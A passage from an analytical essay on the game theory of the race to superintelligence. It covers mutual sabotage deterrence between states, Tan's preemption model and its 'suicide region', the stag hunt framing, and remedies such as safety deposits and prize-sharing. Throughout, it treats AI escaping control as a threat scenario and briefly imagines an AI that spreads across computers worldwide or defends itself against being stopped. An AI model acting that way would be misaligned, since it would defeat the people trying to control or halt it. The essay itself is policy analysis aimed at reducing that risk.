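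Fear of domination lowers the thresholds further, and can easily justify a 1% risk of war even if the AI is perfectly safe. So MAIM can work between governments that don't believe in AI catastrophe. But it protects humanity only if the projects that frighten rival governments are also the ones likely to escape control. Two countries that advanced at the same pace might have little reason to sabotage each other, even while both took the same enormous risk.

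The table overstates the value of sabotage because it treats success as permanent. A damaged project would probably resume after some months, and p would be the same as before unless someone had used the time to make the AI safer or negotiate a moratorium. Around 2010, for example, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. No war followed, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching. The sabotage had only delayed the programme, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States escalated to bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

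### How likely states are to do it

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the frontrunner and China as the laggard. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI). Second, China would then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. Third, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

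Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70%, the second about 60% if the first is true, and the third about 60% if the first two are true. The chance that all three are true is therefore about 25%. On the same figures, there is about a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which could lead to anything from a better-protected race to a nuclear war. By Delaney's estimates, this dangerous outcome is only somewhat less likely than the one MAIM's supporters want.

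His doubts are largely political. The Chinese government might not take superintelligence seriously until too late, or might expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. Attacking a rival's civilian AI projects with missiles is also far outside normal behaviour between states. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives another reason to doubt the first claim. It points out that AGI would bring dominance only if a country could turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which might be slow or fail altogether.

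Work at RAND, an American research organisation, also suggests that governments will hesitate. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. MAIM's supporters mostly worry about the laggard. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the frontrunner is more likely to attack, and it would do so to protect its lead, which would not make its AI safer.

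### Seeing a rival's progress

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how close the other is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to expect mistakes. Rivals can see each other's chips and data centres but not improvements in their algorithms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Progress might come too quickly for spies to report it. It could also happen at a dozen or more laboratories at once, and governments might spread false information about their progress.

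Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. If China bought chips for an ordinary cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. If they missed a real breakthrough, they would do nothing. More spying could reduce these errors, but the secrets that show how close a rival is would also help the spying country catch up or get ahead.

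Replying to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor information raises the chance of conflict. They argue that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least encourages states to share information and inspect each other's data centres. They add that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which should be enough time to notice.

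The first part of this reply is only half convincing. Spies make mistakes in any race, but a government with plans and permission to sabotage is more likely to act on those mistakes. A limited first response makes errors less serious, since damaging one training run by mistake does much less harm than bombing a country by mistake. But it also leads to more false alarms, because a leader who will act at a p of 5% needs very little evidence.

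A long period of suspicion may also be dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Kreps expects the greatest danger in a long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. If p is high, Brundage has the better argument, since knowing how close rivals are helps little if the AI then escapes control. But MAIM would prolong the period that Kreps fears.

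### Deciding when to attack

A nuclear attack is obvious, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem, because a country that advances in small enough steps never gives its rival a clear moment to act. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three.

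Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at AI research that runs without people. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge number of AIs in a rival country were designing their own successors. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably send more drones if it knew that none would ever be shot down.

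This answer works well for deterring a large and sudden step, but less well for a gradual one. A laboratory could leave a few researchers in charge of a process that AIs mostly ran, and the two governments could honestly disagree about whether it had crossed the line. Vague lines also work best when the other side loses little by staying well away from them. B would have to give up some of its most valuable research to keep that distance, and might prefer to find out how far it can go.

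### Hiding, burying and spreading out

B could also make its AI harder to attack. It might put data centres underground, spread training across many sites or keep the project secret. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises an earlier critique he wrote with two colleagues at RAND. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack.

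Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Protecting them would take years and money that B needs for research, so B might fall behind if it tried. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that refusing inspections and fortifying a project would reveal hostile intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps".

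The two sides are partly considering different aims. Delaying one training run might require damaging only a few sites, while ending a country's ability to build AI could require damaging hundreds. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf suggest that the more modest aim is achievable. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, they did only moderate damage but widely disrupted banks and other services. However, those were commercial buildings not designed to survive a war, and a government that expected sabotage would build its data centres differently.

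Some of MAIM's critics want governments to do this. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each hide, disperse and defend its systems so that an attack would fail. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making American AI more resilient, without trying to slow progress or win the race.

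MAIM's supporters instead want data centres that rivals can see and disrupt, preferably far from cities. Mazarr's plan looks better if the main danger is a war that starts by mistake, because neither side would gain much by attacking first. But it has a serious drawback if the main danger is an AI that escapes control, because a data centre that can survive sabotage by a frightened rival can also keep running an AI that someone urgently needs to stop.

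### How the sabotaged state might respond

Wildeford and Delaney think that B could deter sabotage as it deters other attacks. They note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore see a risk of nuclear war even in the first steps of sabotage, and decide that American domination was the lesser evil. A missile strike on a data centre would carry a greater risk.

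Governments have put up with a great deal of hacking. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, considers what the United States might do if China were ahead, and writes that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Delaney adds that starting with small attacks would leave time to negotiate before a full war. But nobody has tried to cripple a project that a nuclear power considered vital to its survival, so past responses to hacking may not predict how a government would respond to such an attack.

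In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that covert attacks make it harder to threaten punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Secrecy therefore protects A, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to show B which activities A won't tolerate, and B can't learn that from an attack it blames on a technical fault or another country. To send that message, A would have to admit to the sabotage, at least privately, and so accept more risk of retaliation.

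Another objection is that sabotage may be too mild to deter anyone. B would lose its AI project by stopping voluntarily and would lose much the same thing if A sabotaged it, so B may as well try. Threats that do little harm to the country carrying them out often do little harm to the target as well. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that B would still have to spend heavily on protection and might choose safer methods to avoid an attack, and that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed B down. This is a reasonable defence, though it makes MAIM less like nuclear deterrence and more like a long campaign of interference. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that such a campaign would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

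### When limited attacks stop working

A's leader faces the original choice again if B can withstand everything short of a major attack. B could do this by protecting its data centres, or by convincing A that it will answer even minor sabotage with nuclear weapons. If the chance that covert interference leads to mutual destruction rose from 1% to 40%, the threshold for a leader with no altruism would rise from 5% to 77%. For the American leader with an altruism weight of 0.1, it would rise from 2% to 33%. For most plausible values of p, the American leader would again attack while the leader with no altruism held back.

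Sacrificing the country makes sense only when limited attacks can no longer stop the AI but a larger one still could. Once the AI has spread to computers around the world, or can defend itself, even a nuclear war might not stop it, and a leader would gain nothing from the sacrifice. The time in between may be short, and could be only weeks if AI research speeds up sharply.

By then the two governments would probably have spent months sabotaging each other. A's leader would have a visible enemy, a reputation for carrying out threats and perhaps some dead citizens to avenge. Schelling expected soldiers in Berlin to create these same motives. They could push a leader into war whether or not the leader cared about the rest of humanity, and even when p was too low to justify war.

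CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Including a round in which cyberattacks had already failed would reveal more about leaders' willingness to sacrifice their own country.

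## Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

Whether to halt one's own AI while a rival is close behind looks like an easier decision than whether to attack the rival's. An AI that escaped A's control would kill everyone, including A's citizens and the people who built it. Self-interest alone should therefore make a developer careful, and more careful the worse the catastrophe would be.

But A's citizens are also in danger from B's AI. If B will deploy it whatever A does, A can't protect them by stopping. In one model of such a race, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when a country deploys. A leader's concern for the rest of humanity then doesn't affect it either, because altruism only makes the catastrophe matter more to the leader.

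### An early model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published one of the first mathematical models of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

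Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the frontrunner leads by Δ. If the frontrunner chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the laggard lets the frontrunner win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the frontrunner can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% if e = 1 and 40% if e = 0.5.

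Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. They considered two teams with e = 1 whose capabilities can differ by as much as their safety levels can. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability, including its own. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because the frontrunner cuts corners when it sees a rival close behind.

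These teams have some reason to be careful, since a team that cuts safety is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. David Tan, a professor of finance, used a different kind of model, in which that reason is absent.

### How the cost of catastrophe cancels

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treats the race as a preemption game, in which each side chooses when to act and wants to act before the other. Two countries can each deploy a superintelligence. Tan calls the one that deploys first the leader and the other the follower. The leader is called the "first mover" here to avoid confusion with national leaders.

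| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | What the superintelligence is worth if it is safe | Varies |
| I | The cost of deploying it | 1 |
| S | The follower's share of V | 0, unless stated |
| π | The chance that it is safe, equal to 1 − p | 0.8 |
| D | What a catastrophe would cost each country | 100 or 1,000 |

The first mover's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

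and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D

If the AI is safe, the first mover keeps most of its value and the follower gets the rest. If it escapes control, both countries lose D. Only the first mover bears I.

A country wants to go first once the first payoff is larger than the second. Both contain the term −(1 − π)D, so it cancels when they are equal, leaving (1 − 2S)πV = I. The value of V at which this happens is the preemption threshold:

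V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

With the values in the table, V_P is 1.25. It stays at 1.25 whether a catastrophe would cost 100 or 1,000.

One limitation Tan lists is that the model assumes both countries would lose the same amount in a catastrophe. The loss cancels out of each country's decision even without this assumption, because a country loses the same amount whether it moves first or follows, whatever the other country stands to lose. It also doesn't matter whether the decision-makers would bear all of the harm or only part of it. Even a head of government who expected to die in the catastrophe, and who cared about the other victims, would race, because standing aside would save nobody.

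The probability of catastrophe, p, doesn't cancel completely, because the prize is worth having only if the AI is safe. V_P is 1.25 when p is 20%, 2 when p is 50%, and 10 when p is 90%. Even 10 is very low if a superintelligence is worth thousands of times what it costs to deploy. The remaining cost may also be small, because developers will have spent most of the money by the time the AI is ready.

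Tan's equations understate the pressure to race in one respect. Tan writes that the follower would lose its sovereignty, but with S = 0 the follower gains nothing and loses nothing. If living under the winner harmed the follower by more than 1.25, the threshold would fall below zero. Each country would then deploy first to stop the other from winning, even if the AI were worth nothing to it.

### The suicide region

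A country without a rival would deploy only if it expected to gain more than it lost, counting the risk of catastrophe. Setting the first mover's payoff to zero gives this break-even threshold:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

In the example, V_S is 26.25 when D is 100, and 251.25 when D is 1,000. If V is between V_P and V_S, a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A catastrophe ten times as bad widens the region tenfold, from 25 to 250, and doesn't delay deployment.

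The next table shows A's expected payoffs when V is 10, inside the region.

| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deploys first | −13 | −193 |
| B deploys first | −20 | −200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, A does better by 7 if it goes first. Both countries would prefer the last row, but Tan leaves it out of the comparison by assuming that B will deploy if A doesn't.

The suicide region exists when V_S is greater than V_P. If S is less than one half, that requires

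D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is zero, so any catastrophe is bad enough. If the follower gets 40%, D must be more than 10. Tan's paper gives a different condition, which contains V even though neither threshold does. It also measures the gap as V_P − V_S and reports that this grows with D, but it falls. The conclusion that the region widens is still correct if the gap is measured as V_S − V_P.

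When I is small and S is zero, the region covers almost every prize worth less than p/(1 − p) times D. That limit is a quarter of D if p is 20%, and all of D if p is 50%. Few people would value any prize as highly as their country's survival, so by most people's values a race at a p of 50% is well inside the region. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan observes that nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding. He argues that governments may build this one because they think defeat would be worse.

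Racing also takes away time that could be used to make the AI safer. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the research time, λ is the speed of learning, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. If one year of research gives a π of 0.8, two years give 0.96. With D at 100, the second year would lower V_S from 26.25 to about 5.2, which would make many more prizes worth the risk. Both countries would benefit from the extra year of research, but neither dares to take it.

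Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the more of those resources go into speed. Above a certain number, the companies race even though the expected value of reaching superintelligence is negative. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit the companies whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

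### Why nuclear danger is different

Nuclear war would also be a disaster for both sides, and yet the fear of it does seem to restrain them. Tan attributes the difference to what happens to a country that waits. Let π now be the chance that a surprise attack destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons, and D the cost of retaliation if it doesn't. A country that holds back keeps the peace it already has, so its payoff is zero. D appears only in the attacker's payoff and has nothing to cancel against. The prize that would justify an attack is then

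(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With a π of 0.8 and a D of 100, this is 26.25, the same as the break-even threshold for AI. If the enemy has a reliable second strike, π is close to zero, and at a π of 1% the prize would have to be worth 10,000. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) likewise credits the second strike with preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

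However, waiting is safe only if the other side waits too. Schelling pointed out that if two countries could each disarm the other, both might be tempted to attack for fear of being attacked. The ability to strike back removes most of that temptation, since neither side gains much by going first. In the AI race, A would need a similar reason to believe that B had little to gain. Tan doesn't see one, because if B's AI were safe, B would dominate A, and if it weren't, A could not retaliate in any way that mattered.

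### When the side that fears catastrophe races harder

So far both countries' AIs have been equally dangerous. Suppose instead that A gives its own AI a probability π_self of being safe and gives B's a lower probability, π_rival. If the winner takes everything, A's gain from going first is

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

D now matters, but in the opposite direction from what one might expect. The last term is the harm A expects to prevent by keeping B from deploying, and Tan calls it the saviour premium. The more A fears a catastrophe, the more it gains by going first. The preemption threshold becomes

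V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

With the same numbers and a D of 100, an advantage of one percentage point lowers the threshold from 1.25 to zero. A would release an AI that was worth nothing and had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, because A thought B's AI had a 21% chance. If D is 1,000, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point has the same effect.

Altruism makes D larger because the leader also counts foreign deaths. On the population figures used earlier, a catastrophe is about 24 times as bad for an impartial American leader as for one who counts only Americans, so the impartial leader needs only a twenty-fourth of the safety advantage to lower the threshold to zero. Concern for humanity can speed up a race if each side believes its own AI is safer, and some AI companies say they are racing for the sake of safety.

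They could be right, because if one of two AIs is certain to be deployed, everyone is better off if it is the safer one. But A and B can't both have the safer AI, and each will tend to think it does, because it knows its own precautions in detail and can only guess at the other's. Tan relates this to the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom and colleagues described in 2016. If several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, whoever most underestimates the risk is likely to take that step.

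The premium can also work in reverse. If A thinks B's AI is ten percentage points safer than its own, A's threshold rises from 1.25 to 13.75 when D is 100. A leader who feared catastrophe would then be more willing to let B win. An independent safety assessment that both sides trusted could therefore slow the side with the more dangerous AI, though it might also encourage the other.

Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would frighten governments into slowing down, though some people hope it would. Tan's example is an AI that cuts off power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid. The accident might convince both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that wouldn't change V_P, and a side that trusted its own precautions would have more reason to hurry. I think this is too pessimistic, because an accident would also give people evidence about p and might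 destroy a developer's confidence that its own AI was the safer one. Tan accepts that a severe enough accident could help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### Making the first mover pay

To see how far the payoffs would have to change, Tan works out what a planner acting for both countries would do. The planner adds the two payoffs together and deploys only if the total is positive, which requires V to be greater than

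V_social = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

This is 51.25 when D is 100, about twice the break-even threshold, because the planner counts both countries' losses. Even this planner ignores losses in other countries, which hold nearly four-fifths of humanity if the race is between the United States and China.

One of Tan's remedies is a penalty, D_private, that only the first mover pays if its AI turns out to be unsafe. Because the follower doesn't face it, it doesn't cancel, and the preemption threshold rises to

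(I + (1 − π)D_private) / ((1 − 2S)π)

If the winner takes everything, a penalty equal to D eliminates the suicide region, and a penalty of 2D raises the threshold to the planner's level.

Nobody could collect the penalty after everyone had died. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money in advance, either with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. This differs slightly from the equation, in which a developer pays only if its AI is unsafe. A certain loss deters more than a possible loss of the same size. When D is 100, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as a penalty of 200.

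Tan admits that no company or government could post even a deposit of that kind in full if D were the value of everything humanity could lose. He thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people survive, but argues that smaller deposits would still help prevent total ones, because the same faults in an AI could cause either. A developer that expected to dominate the world might still gladly give up its deposit. Governments could require deposits from their own companies, but the United States and China would each have to agree to put their money beyond their own reach.

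### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the gains. Under a windfall clause, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020, the winner would be bound in advance to share what it earned from AI. If the two countries split the gains equally, neither has anything to gain by being first, and V_P becomes infinite. The share that raises V_P to the planner's threshold is

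S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

This share is 48.8% when D is 100 and 49.9% when D is 1,000. At that share V_S also equals the planner's threshold, so the suicide region disappears. Smaller shares have little effect. Giving the follower 40% raises V_P only from 1.25 to 6.25, far below the planner's 51.25.

The remedies work better together. If the follower gets 40%, the penalty needed to reach 51.25 falls from 200 to 36.

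Prize-sharing would require the winner to keep its promise after becoming powerful enough to break it. Tan sets S close to zero because he expects the winner to dominate everyone else, and a country in that position could ignore a treaty. Money is also easier to share than military power. Prize-sharing therefore looks more promising for companies under the same government than for rival superpowers.

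### If stopping changes what the rival does

The cancellation depends on the assumption that B will deploy an equally dangerous AI even if A holds back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the popular version of this assumption as "if we don't build it, then they will".

To test it, let q be the probability that B deploys if A holds back, and let p_B be the probability that B's AI would then cause a catastrophe. With S = 0, A's threshold is

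V = (I + (p − q p_B)D) / (1 − p)

Tan's main result is the case where q = 1 and p_B = p. The nuclear standoff is the case where q = 0, and the saviour premium is the case where q = 1 and p_B is greater than p. D has no effect only if q × p_B = p. The table shows A's threshold for different responses by B, with p at 20%.

| What B does if A holds back | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly deploys, with a 21% risk | 0 | Below 0 |
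| Certainly deploys, with a 20% risk | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Certainly deploys, with a 19% risk | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| Certainly deploys, with a 15% risk | 7.5 | 63.75 |
| Deploys nine times in ten, with a 20% risk | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Deploys half the time, with a 20% risk | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| Never deploys | 26.25 | 251.25 |

Small changes in B's behaviour matter a lot because D multiplies them. If A's restraint lowers B's risk by one percentage point, A's threshold doubles when D is 100 and rises elevenfold when D is 1,000. The formula also understates the case for waiting, because it ignores A's option to deploy a safer AI later.

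Restraint by A could make B safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a frontrunner with a bigger lead can take more precautions and still win. If e is 0.5 and A falls from 0.2 behind B to 0.4 behind, B's chance of causing a disaster drops from 60% to 20%.

The size of the catastrophe matters in that model too. Enmity, e, measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so in Tan's terms it is V/(V + D). If V is 10 and the lead is 0.05, the frontrunner chooses a safety level of 0.1 when D is 10, 0.55 when D is 100, and complete safety when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe does slow the race here, because the laggard would have to take extra risks to win.

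Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a single laboratory could reduce the risk of catastrophe by holding back. In his scenario, three laboratories each use half of their computing power to make their AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a published forecast. If one laboratory almost stops this work, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for it to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6%.

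Most of the fall from 75% to 57% comes directly from the laboratory that stops. By Gan's formula, the chance would fall to about 61% even if the other two carried on as before, because each laboratory's AI is a separate source of danger in his model. Tan's race, by contrast, ends when the first AI is deployed. If several developers are likely to deploy dangerous systems, one developer can reduce the risk by stopping even if nobody follows.

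In Gan's model, the laboratories still race. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and going faster improves its chance of winning. The prospect of catastrophe therefore affects their choices, but too little to stop the race.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. If the danger is high enough, a frontrunner that is only just within the limits of safety gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races. The frontrunner loses some of its lead, but it avoids a period of danger because the rival needs time to catch up.

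A's restraint can influence B's decisions only if B notices it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. Tan also thinks monitoring could help. If A could confirm that B was a year away from a working AI, A could ignore V_P for most of that year and deploy only if V was above V_S. But he warns that monitoring could be dangerous near the end of the race, because the side that was behind might rush out an unfinished AI if it saw its rival about to deploy.

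Tan's assumption is most realistic at that stage, which is the one he set out to model. If B has a finished AI and will release it within days, A can change little by holding back. A year or two earlier, B may still be deciding how fast to go and how much to spend on safety, and A's restraint could affect both decisions. A government that waits for clear proof of danger may get it too late to influence its rival in this way.

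## When self-interest is enough for both sides to stop

In Tan's scenario, countries A and B race because each is certain that the other will build the AI anyway. If each would stop once the other did, stopping would mean that neither country built it. Either leader could then refuse the gamble of building it, even if they cared only about their own country.

Supporters of racing doubt that countries can choose to stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one who wrote that the winner takes all, "and there is no pause button". Whether they are right depends on which of two games the countries are playing.

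### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, and a rabbit if not.

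The same AI race can be either game. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 10 if it builds a safe superintelligence first, −10 if its rival does, and −90 if there is a catastrophe. If neither builds, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI matters. The table below shows the expected payoffs when p is 5%, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| p = 5% | B stops | B races |
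| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If B stops, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by stopping. If B races, A gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by stopping. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −4.5 each, although both would get 0 if they stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now let p be 20%.

| p = 20% | B stops | B races |
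| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A still does better to race if B races, but if B stops, A now loses 10 by racing. Two outcomes are stable, both countries racing and both stopping, because in each case neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Both would much rather stop. This is a stag hunt, in which the only obstacle to stopping is that neither country is confident the other will stop too.

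*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks committed neither man to anything, but they are what one would expect from players in a stag hunt, who each prefer to stop if the others will.

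### How high p has to be

Let W be the value of winning safely, which Tan called V, and let D be the cost of a catastrophe to one country. A country that races while its rival stops expects (1 − p)W − pD. A country that stops gets 0. So mutual stopping is stable if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which is the same as

p > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if D = W, 10% if D = 9W and 1% if D = 99W. People who think an agreement would need p to be well above 50% are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the harm from a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of winning.

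Leaders could work out their own ratio of D to W by asking what odds they would accept. If a leader would accept at most a 10% chance of national extinction for a 90% chance of supremacy, their D is 9W. Most people would probably set their limit below 10%.

The formula doesn't include the harm from losing to the rival, because a country that is sure its rival will stop doesn't expect to lose to it. That harm matters a great deal when the country is less sure.

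### How much the catastrophe counts

Let q again be the probability that B builds the AI even if A holds back. If B stops, A gains (1 − p)W − pD by racing. If B races, the danger is the same whether A joins in or not, so D cancels and A gains (1 − p)W. This assumes, as the two tables do, that losing is as bad as winning is good. Putting the two cases together, A does better to stop if

(1 − q)pD > (1 − p)W

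When q is 1, the left side is zero, so A races however terrible the catastrophe would be, which is Tan's result. When q is 0, D counts in full and the condition becomes the threshold above. For values of q in between, D counts in proportion to the chance that B will really stop. Tan's equations give the same condition if deployment costs nothing and the two AIs are equally dangerous.

The models are mathematically consistent with each other and can assume an equally bad catastrophe, but they differ in their assumptions about what the rival will do. Tan's assumption suits the last days of a race, while the stag hunt suits an earlier stage.

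The next table shows the highest q at which A still does better to stop.

| p | D = W | D = 9W | D = 99W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | A always races | A always races | 81% |
| 10% | A always races | 0% | 91% |
| 20% | A always races | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | 0% | 89% | 99% |

If p is well above the threshold, A can tolerate a lot of doubt about B. Fear of domination lowers that tolerance. When p is 20% and D is 9W, the highest q A can accept falls from 56% to 29% if losing to B is five times as bad as winning is good, and to 20% if losing is as bad as a catastrophe.

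*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar point using the example of a government that puts its own survival above everything. The government believes that an AI it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. It considers Chinese domination as bad as an AI catastrophe, so it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. An inspection scheme that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision without changing the government's values.

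They call the game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, each side should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that the other will. The numbers are invented, and a smaller benefit from cooperating would require more trust. If both holding back were worth 3 to each country instead of 10, each would have to be at least 50% sure.

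Katzke and Futerman also argue that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. A superintelligence is worth racing for only if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but an AI that powerful could also overwhelm its maker's army. To stay ahead of rivals, it would have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Rivals who saw it coming might go to war. Even winning the race could destroy democracy in the winning country, because a handful of people would control the AI.

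This is a good argument for a high D but a weaker one for a high p, because someone could believe that a superintelligence would be both decisive and fairly easy to control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so their reasoning alone can't show that p is above the threshold.

### When a careful country can still win

In the games so far, a country that stops gives up any chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a "pause" in which a country can still win. A country that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down but makes its AI completely safe. A country that races skips some precautions, gaining speed worth 0.15 on the paper's capability scale but creating a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least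 a 10% chance of a disaster that severe.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Δ | The frontrunner's lead in capability | 0 to 0.3 |
| u | The winner's advantage; the loser gets 1 − u | 1, unless stated |
| C | The cost of losing control of the AI, where a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence | 0.1, unless stated |

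C is the same as D/W in the simpler model. If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when they are level and 88% when the lead is 0.2.

Let P be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. By the formulas in the appendix of Roussel and colleagues, a country does better to pause against a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (u/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))P − 1

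and against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85u/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)P − 1

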